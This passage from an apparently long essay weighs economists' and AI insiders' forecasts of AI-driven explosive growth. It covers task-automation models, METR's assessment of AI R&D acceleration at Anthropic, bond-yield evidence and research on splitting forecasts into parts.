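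Output rises by 43 percent if the people who used to do the automated tasks now produce nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, *b* also rises to 1.43 and the total becomes 1.43 ÷ 0.7 = 2.04, so output about doubles. With 90 percent of tasks automated, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers produce nothing and a hundredfold if they move.

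Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, derive the general formula for workers who stay put in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and Erdil and Besiroglu derive the one for workers who move. If *f* is the share of tasks that AI can't do and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ *f*)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if workers stay put

(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if workers move

| Elasticity | 30% automated, workers stay | 30% automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
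|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 2.9 times | 4.2 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

These are one-off increases, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A doubling spread over 20 years adds 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, and a hundredfold increase over the same period adds about 26.

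Four quantities determine which cell of the table applies, and economists can supply only some of them. They can estimate the elasticity of substitution, although they haven't agreed on its value. A review that Erdil and Besiroglu cite puts it between 0.45 and 0.87 in the United States, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The review's range is for substitution between capital and labour, but the formula needs the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti note that the two differ once firms can reassign tasks from people to machines.

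Labour economists, and people who know how long it takes to train and license a nurse, should judge whether workers would move to other jobs. Engineers and people who do the jobs know most about the share of tasks that AI can't do, and engineers also have to judge whether AI's output could be free and unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only ten times today's input on every task, total output could rise no more than tenfold, even with everything automated.

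Whether AI automates 30 or 90 percent of tasks matters more than most of the dispute about the elasticity. An economist who puts the elasticity at 0.3 would expect automating 30 percent of tasks to raise output by 17 percent, and one who puts it at 0.5 would expect 43 percent. Both would expect output to more than double if 90 percent of tasks were automated.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI that does all cognitive work for free. They assume that this work earns a third of national income, and with their elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 19 percent. In their example, the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work afterwards. If all of them moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. Both gains are far from explosive growth because people would still do every physical task, with the same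 stock of machines.

### When investment can make workers

Erdil and Besiroglu note that investment today can produce more machines but not more people. In their model labour earns 70 percent of income, so doubling the machines multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or 1.23. They cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or 1.25. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^0.62, or 1.54. Because output less than doubles, the gains from one round of investment are too small to fund the next, and growth doesn't speed up.

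If AI could do all work, doubling the machines and computers would also double the workforce, and that alone could double output. With the research effect, output would rise by a factor of 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Each round of investment would then pay for a larger one, and growth would keep accelerating. The exponent 1.32 is the sum of 1 for machines and AI workers and 0.32 for research. Growth would still accelerate if doubling every machine and AI worker fell somewhat short of doubling output, because the sum only has to exceed 1. The first exponent could therefore be as low as 0.69.

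Besiroglu described an earlier loop of this kind in an October 2025 talk at Stanford, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth settled at 2 to 3 percent a year. On this account, AI workers would restart it. Other economists give institutions such as property rights the main credit for growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason for less confidence.

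Some weak points in the argument are engineering questions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. They also calculated that if an AI worker cost $15,000, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow 30 percent a year, but that figure covers a computer and no robot body. They put the price of an industrial welding robot at about $100,000. If half of all AI workers needed one, the average cost would be $65,000, and the same formula would require the economy to save 56 percent of its output. Robot makers know more than growth theorists about how quickly the price of robots could fall.

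*GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model that produced the 30 percent forecast, links investment in chips to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to growth. According to Cunningham, growth in the model reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. But the model has a single planner choosing investment for the whole world, and the planner's best choice for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a fifth of world output and far more than any market or government spent. The model shows what an economy could do if everyone were sure that AI would pay off.

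Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that AI automates the least demanding ones first. In their scenario with 18 percent growth, AI automates every task, and wages fall by about 85 percent because people then compete with machines that investment can multiply. In another scenario, there is no limit to how much computing a task can require, so people always keep some work. Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complements. They therefore agree with Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks limit growth, and they get 18 percent by assuming that AI removes every bottleneck.

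Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by 2100. The growth theory in their argument is sound economics, but their estimate also depends on judgments about chips, robots and politics.

### Davidson's report

Tom Davidson, who was not an academic economist, wrote one of the first long studies of this question for Open Philanthropy in 2021. Davidson examined what each of the main theories of growth implies if machines can replace human labour. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the report, most of the theories that explain the long acceleration in growth before 1900 also predict explosive growth in that case. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

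Open Philanthropy had economists review Davidson's report and published their reviews. This is close to Ballantyne's advice that people who work outside their field shouldn't do it alone. A growth economist can check whether Davidson described each theory correctly and whether explosive growth follows from it. But whether and when AI could replace most workers isn't an economic question, so the reviewers had no such advantage in judging it. A favourable review therefore supports the claim that full automation would lead to fast growth, but not any estimate of how likely full automation is.

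Specialists have since taken the argument seriously. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson's report beside papers by Korinek and other academics that raise the possibility of explosive growth. They add that this work describes theoretical possibilities, whereas they measured how automation has affected growth so far. Davidson went on to write with economists, including Korinek. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one result, a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation goes fast enough. Readers have more reason to trust Davidson's economics now than in 2021, because people able to find mistakes in it have had years to look.

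### Why growth might speed up slowly

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, the share of tasks done by machines in the American economy rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Owners of capital received only 42 percent of income in 2023. Workers earned the rest, though they did only a fifth of the tasks, because those tasks were scarce and were the weak links in production.

Jones and Tonetti also explain why the gains from automation come late. A firm replaces a worker with a machine at about the time the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come afterwards, because the machine improves at least 3 percentage points a year faster than a person. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have missed 87 percent of the TFP growth that followed. The method's weakness is that Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find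 out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

In a March 2026 draft whose numbers they call preliminary, they then projected growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if the growth rate stayed the same. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

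The gap between the projections comes down to one quantity. Jones and Tonetti show that growth eventually explodes if roughly

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

is greater than 1. The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. It was 1.7 percent for American business, which gives 0.98, and 4 percent for the computer industry, which gives 2.07. The slow projection thus lies almost exactly on the line between steady and explosive growth, although an economy just past the line would take a very long time to show it. Economists can estimate past automation rates, but whether the next one will be nearer to 2 or to 4 depends on how fast AI improves and how fast firms hand over work.

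The fast projection starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the latest rise in US labour productivity, so the economy isn't on that path yet.

Some readers think that even the fast projection is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, one of the most optimistic superforecasters in the survey by Karger and colleagues, puts the fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040 but expects at least 30 percent, mainly because the superforecaster expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. This disagreement is about AI, so Jones's standing as a growth economist is no reason to prefer Jones's date.

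Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more technical criticism. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to more than 40 years of data, but AI might change the numbers it holds constant. Researchers with AI may find new ideas more easily. Firms will aim their inventions at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks equally. The model also leaves out digital workers whose numbers grow through investment, who are central to Erdil and Besiroglu's case. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a working model, and nobody can yet say how much they would speed up projected growth.

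Jones is less sceptical than some summaries suggest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents an essay by Jones as a case for small effects in the medium term. The essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but argues that weak links will delay the large gains. It therefore gives more support to an argument against explosive growth in the 2030s than to an argument against explosive growth at any time.

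### Where the economists' data stop

Jones's best historical evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during that time, and none changed the rate for long. People today have about 100 million times the computing power that the best computers offered in the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Someone who had correctly predicted in 1970 that the price of computing would fall, and forecast explosive growth on that basis, would have been wrong about growth.

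Economists who rely on this record are confident. Alma Mater reports a survey in which leading growth economists, including Jones, overwhelmingly expected growth of around 2 percent a year over the next century, and most were 90 percent sure it would stay between 1 and 4 percent. The fast projection Jones has since published is far outside that range.

The historical record comes entirely from economies where people still had work to do after each new machine arrived. It is good evidence about AI that automates 30 percent of tasks but poor evidence about AI that does everything, which no country has experienced. Earlier technologies did automate that large a share of tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines took over another 39 percent of all tasks between 1950 and 2000 without any growth explosion. Economists' estimates of the elasticity have the same limit as the historical record,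 since they come from times when most industries still needed people.

Economists have the advantage over AI researchers on adoption. They have measured how electricity and computers spread, and Goldman Sachs's economists found that productivity booms tend to begin about 20 years after the breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted the technology. Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it resembles electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it resembles computers and the internet in the United States around 2000.

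People had to install earlier technologies, rewrite procedures and train staff. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that AI could do part of that work, for example by preparing the documents that regulators require. If so, forecasts based on the earlier lags would overestimate how long AI takes to adopt. An economist can say how much of the earlier delay came from such work, and an engineer can say whether current systems can do it.

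It is harder to say which experts to heed on regulation. The IMF economists estimated that existing rules on professions, data and AI safety could cut Europe's gains by more than 30 percent, assuming the rules halve AI's reach in the work they cover. That assumption is a guess about law, which is outside their field. Erdil and Besiroglu support their doubts about regulation with the example of Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers defeated both bans. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict AI at home, as many countries have done with nuclear power.

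Economists also know what the growth statistics count. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so if the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods is 0.5, AI that made all software free would raise measured output by only roughly 2 percent, no matter how much of it people used. Longer and healthier lives, which Conversable Economist suggests may be AI's greatest benefit, would hardly appear in measured output. An AI researcher who predicts that AI will cure most diseases therefore needs an economist's help to judge whether growth would reach 20 percent as a result.

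Economists' models disagree most about the last few tasks to be automated. In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth rises for a while and then falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slow version, the two cases look the same for 75 years. American data since 1950 don't show whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest the work of nurses, electricians and kindergarten teachers as candidates, and people in those jobs know more about this question than growth economists do.

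## How much should incentives and inside information change an expert's weight?

A machine learning engineer can judge how fast AI is improving, and an engineer at a leading AI company seems even better placed. Suppose such an engineer predicts that AI will do most office work by 2030. They may have used a model that the public won't see for months. They may also own shares that would rise if investors believed the prediction, and they may have joined the company because they already expected something similar. Listeners tend not to separate these facts, so some trust the forecast because the engineer works there, and others dismiss it for the same reason.

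The engineer's access to the unreleased model gives them information, their shares give them an interest, and their career choice introduces selection. The information is a reason to move towards the engineer's view, but only on the questions it covers. The importance of the interest depends on the direction and strength of the bias it creates. Because of selection, the engineer's colleagues probably agree with them for reasons that predate anything they learned at work.

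### An outside check on insiders

Outsiders can rarely check what a company's staff have seen. But from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview about 15 employees. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause.

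According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. The main measure was how quickly a combined score on many benchmarks rose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report how much this estimate depended on METR's method.

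| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Rates that would not have surprised METR's team | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes, such as hiring, probably mattered more a year earlier.

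Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers where the gaps were, but conceded they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

A reader who distrusts Anthropic therefore has to trust METR instead, which is an improvement because METR has less at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team also hadn't expected much acceleration, and evidence that changed their minds is more convincing than evidence that confirmed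 what they expected.

Mowshowitz reports that inside information about the newest unreleased models raised the published estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, a much smaller change than METR got by varying its assumptions. The unreleased models were more useful for judging whether the acceleration would last. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump in early 2026 and then returned to its old pace, but the newer models made that less likely.

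METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This finding bears on whether AI research can keep speeding itself up, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. None of the evidence concerned how quickly hospitals or law firms adopt AI, or how adoption affects output. An insider's view deserves extra weight on what AI will be able to do next year, but a few months' head start adds almost nothing to a forecast of growth in the 2040s.

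### What staff believe about their own speed

Employees' impressions are weaker evidence than the data their company holds. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast, on average. METR gave this estimate little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected to the small sample and the wording, and noted that people judge such effects badly, as its first trial with programmers had shown. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely that spring.

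A twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, starts from the fact that AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by

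2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10, close to what the staff reported. But the match depends on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If work counted for 70 percent, the fourfold to ninefold increase would shrink to roughly threefold to fivefold.

### Which way an interest pushes

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. Cynics would expect a company in that position to exaggerate, and some of its publications fit that expectation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code output is a poor measure of how much its models are improving.

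In August, however, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. A reader who had adjusted the public claim downward because of the share sale would have moved further from METR's estimate.

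The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outsiders can't tell whether honest doubt or self-interest kept the August figure below two.

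Attitudes to regulation are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. New rules might protect a large company from smaller rivals, but they might also reduce its sales.

So far, outsiders have made bigger mistakes by ignoring insiders than by believing them, at least about AI's abilities. By Todd's scores, for example, the heads of AI companies were closer to the truth than superforecasters or the public. Mowshowitz notes that company staff had been saying for some time that AI research was accelerating, while the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected it to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 as before. Outsiders were also cautious about larger effects. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration only about a 20 percent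 chance, even if AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects.

Economists also have interests that they don't formally declare. Wrongly predicting 20 percent growth would hurt an economist's reputation more than wrongly predicting 2 percent, a mistake many colleagues would share. There is less evidence on how much this matters. Karger and colleagues reported their survey answers by group, so economists could have predicted explosive growth with little risk to their reputations. Their typical forecast was still modest, even for the rapid scenario. Jones and Korinek, both prominent economists, have published projections of growth near or above 10 percent. Most economists therefore probably believe their low forecasts, though their training may have taught them which forecasts are considered serious.

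### Believers who choose the job

Job choice can create a large gap in opinion between AI staff and everyone else, even if nobody in either group has learned anything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 graduates expect AI to transform the economy by 2040. Half of these believers take jobs in AI, and so do a tenth of the other 900. The AI industry then has 50 believers and 90 doubters, and the rest of the economy has 50 believers and 810 doubters. A pollster would find that 36 percent of AI staff expect a transformation, compared with 6 percent of everyone else, and might wrongly conclude that AI staff know something others don't.

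The same selection happens among people who work on the risks of AI, and probably among people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about it. Economists who think AI unimportant mostly write about something else, so the published research on AI and growth overrepresents economists who think it matters. Selection may also be why people at conferences on artificial general intelligence were much surer than the most-cited researchers that machines would soon surpass humans.

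Selection explains why a group started with high forecasts but not why the same people later raised them, so changes in forecasts are better evidence than their levels. On the LEAP panel, for example, the superforecasters raised their rating of AI's importance by more than the experts did. The organisers recruited the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects, so early enthusiasm for AI can't account for the rise.

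### When to subtract and when to discount

A little algebra shows what to do with a bias. Write an expert's forecast of growth as

x = g + b + e

where g is the true figure, b is a bias that everyone in the expert's position shares, and e is the expert's own error, with variance s². If a forecaster knows b, they can subtract it, and the corrected forecast is as good as an unbiased expert's. If they know only that b could be high or low, with an average of zero and a variance of v, there is nothing to subtract. The forecast then misses by a variance of s² + v. When two forecasts have independent errors, the most accurate average weights each by 1 divided by its variance.

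Suppose an AI researcher forecasts 8 percent growth and an economist 3 percent, and each has a personal error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so s² is 4. With no bias, they get equal weight and the average is 5.5 percent. If AI researchers are known to overshoot by 2 points, the researcher's figure becomes 6 and the average 4.5. If their bias is unknown, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, the researcher's variance is 4 + 16 = 20. The weights are proportional to 1/20 and 1/4, or one-sixth and five-sixths, and the average is 3.8 percent. If the unknown bias has a mean of 2 points and the same standard deviation, the forecaster should subtract 2 from the researcher's figure and use the lower weight, which gives 3.5 percent.

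Asking more researchers doesn't remove a bias that they share. The average of 100 researchers has a variance of 4/100 + 16 = 16.04, so their combined weight against the one economist is only 20 percent, compared with 17 percent for a single researcher. Without the shared bias, their combined weight would be 99 percent.

The example assumes that economists have no bias of their own. If caution, or models based on years without advanced AI, biased their forecasts by an equally uncertain amount, the two single experts would have equal weight again. A forecaster who discounts only the group they distrust in effect assumes that the other group has no bias.

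Forecasters have to estimate the size of b from scored forecasts. Todd found that company leaders' promises about AI have usually come true late, so a forecaster can push such dates back. Nobody has scored long-range forecasts of growth under advanced AI, so a researcher's shares are a reason to give their growth forecast less weight, but not to lower it by any particular amount.

### Interest rates as a check on talk

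Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists look to market prices for a more honest forecast. But the share prices of AI companies mainly reflect expected profits, and people may also buy the shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, a 1 percent yearly chance of such an upheaval is enough to make AI shares roughly twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares.

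Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should push rates up. In a simple version of this theory,

change in real rate = 2 × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

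The formula multiplies expected growth by 2, an assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If investors came to expect 5 percent growth instead of 2, real interest rates would rise by 6 percentage points. Chow and colleagues pointed out that rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

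Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they are compatible with investors giving it a one in ten chance. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that an extreme outcome will make a 30-year bond worthless to them before it pays out. They will pay about 10 percent less for it, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. At a 50 percent chance, the yield would rise by more than 2 points.

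The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) studies US government bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus users moved their forecast date for general AI earlier. Taken literally, the simple formula implies that a typical release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, though either would be an odd effect for good news about AI.

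Other economists have explained how yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet safe interest rates fall to almost zero. Households that expect to lose out from AI may value safe bonds more. In Maresca's earlier model (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, and rates rise.

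*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, offers another explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up study by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell around releases of models that only their makers can run and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. We wouldn't expect that difference if AI progress simply affected growth, and growth affected interest rates.

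Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show what investors expect it to do. Economists disagree even about whether expecting an AI boom should raise or lower interest rates, so the bond market is like an expert with an unknown bias. A forecaster who would otherwise put the chance of explosive growth by 2050 at 10 percent has little reason to change that number because of bond yields.

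## Does splitting a forecast by discipline make it more accurate?

To estimate how likely explosive growth is, a forecaster can ask engineers about AI's abilities and economists about its effect on growth, then combine the answers. The forecaster can't get that estimate from interest rates or from any single group of experts. Psychologists have run experiments on breaking questions into parts since the 1970s, but the case for giving the parts to different people rests mostly on mathematical theory.

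### Breaking an estimate into parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half of the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of the film that was in colour. The researchers then calculated the answer from these estimates.

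Error here is the larger of the estimate and the true figure divided by the smaller, so if the truth was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 were both wrong by a factor of 5. Students who estimated the parts did worse than those who estimated the answer directly in only one of 13 comparisons. Estimating the parts helped most on the questions students knew least about. For American tobacco production, 64 percent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the estimates built from parts. For the number of American families, the two methods did about equally well.

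MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, later found a narrower benefit. They gave ten questions to 280 people, who again answered either directly or in parts. The table shows the typical error on seven of the questions.

| Question | True figure | Direct estimate wrong by a factor of | Estimate from parts wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year, US | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
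| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown a year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question made estimates more accurate for five of the six large numbers and less accurate for three of the four small ones. People have little feel for numbers in the millions, and splitting can let them work with more familiar ones. But splitting the question about Argentine immigrants required people to estimate the US population, a much larger number than the answer. Their estimates of the parts also varied as widely as their direct estimates of the answer, so the errors multiplied.

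MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a question only if people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Otherwise, splitting can make estimates less accurate, even when people are recalling their own lives. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many phone calls they had made at work, and those who answered in parts overstated the number more than the others did.

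As with the number of car accidents, few people have any intuition about how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, so Cotra was probably right to build that estimate from parts. Economic growth in the 2040s is also very uncertain, but it is a small number, and people know that it has usually been about 2 percent. The experiments therefore give less reason to expect splitting to improve a growth forecast.

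Many AI forecasts are probabilities, and there is less research on splitting those. The method uses the rule

P(fast growth) = P(capable AI) × P(fast growth, if capable AI) + P(no capable AI) × P(fast growth, if not)

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Probabilities built from parts were more accurate than direct ones, partly because combining several judgments cancelled out random errors. But Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested 36 people on forecasts of real events, a task closer to forecasting AI, and found that probabilities built from parts were no better calibrated than direct ones. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,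 found only weak evidence either way on whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts.

### Giving the parts to specialists

In these experiments, one person estimated every part. Political theorists have studied what happens when a group judges the parts together. Suppose three judges on a panel each answer yes or no.

| Judge | Will AI be able to do most office work by 2035? | If so, will growth pass 10 percent? | Will both happen? |
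|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economist | Yes | No | No |
| Superforecaster | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority says yes to both parts and no to the conclusion that follows from them. The political theorist Christian List calls this a discursive dilemma. In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (List, 2005), he explains that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. He and Philip Pettit proved that a group can't always reach complete and consistent conclusions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from its members, gives everyone equal weight and treats every question the same way.

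The panel could vote only on the conclusion, which gives no, or vote on the two parts and work out the conclusion from them, which gives yes. List also describes a "distributed premise-based procedure", in which each subgroup votes only on the part it specialises in. If the engineer decides what AI will be able to do and the economist decides what that would do to growth, the answer is no, but it would be yes with an economist who expects explosive growth from full automation. A forecaster who uses this method therefore has to choose the specialists as carefully as the questions.

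The case for splitting a forecast comes from the mathematics of voting. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. But someone who is right 60 percent of the time on each of two parts will recognise a true conclusion only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time, so a larger group voting directly on the conclusion would be more likely to miss it. To avoid this, each person must be right at least 71 percent of the time on each of two parts, or 87 percent on each of the five questions that make up a forecast of transformation.

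Suppose a panel of three engineers and three economists judges the two questions in the table. Each person is right 70 percent of the time in their own field and 55 percent in the other, and their errors are independent. The panel can vote on the conclusion, with at least four votes needed for a yes, or each profession can vote on the question in its own field.

| What happens | Chance that a vote on the conclusion is right | Chance that specialists voting on the parts are right |
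|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable and growth passes 10 percent | 16% | 61% |
| AI becomes capable but growth stays below 10 percent | 97% | 83% |

The specialists are much better at recognising a coming transformation, but they raise more false alarms. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, prove a similar point for groups in which everyone votes on every part. Voting on the parts is always better for being right for the right reasons, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the final answer matters.

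Dividing up the questions also makes each group smaller, so specialising has to raise members' accuracy enough to make up for it. List calculates that if everyone on a panel of about 50 people is right 60 percent of the time, splitting the panel between two questions makes it more accurate if specialisation raises that figure to just over 64 percent. With four questions, the figure would need to be more than 69 percent.

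The evidence on specialists suggests that these modest improvements aren't guaranteed. DellaVigna and Pope found no clear difference in how accurately economists and psychologists predicted the results of experiments. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and AI experts gave almost the same probabilities for AI's progress, so using only the AI experts' answers to that question would have changed little. Specialists had a clearer advantage in forecasting AI's abilities in the 2022 tournament.

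The assumption that errors are independent is even harder to defend, because people in one field often make the same mistake, as AI researchers did about mathematics in 2024.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each stage, or about a 2 percent chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

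Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely, a mistake the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists several causes. People may forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage, or find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. Some stages may be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. People also avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

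Small errors can have a large effect. The five invented probabilities in the first section had a product of about 13 percent. If caution had made each of them ten points too low, the right answer would be

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27

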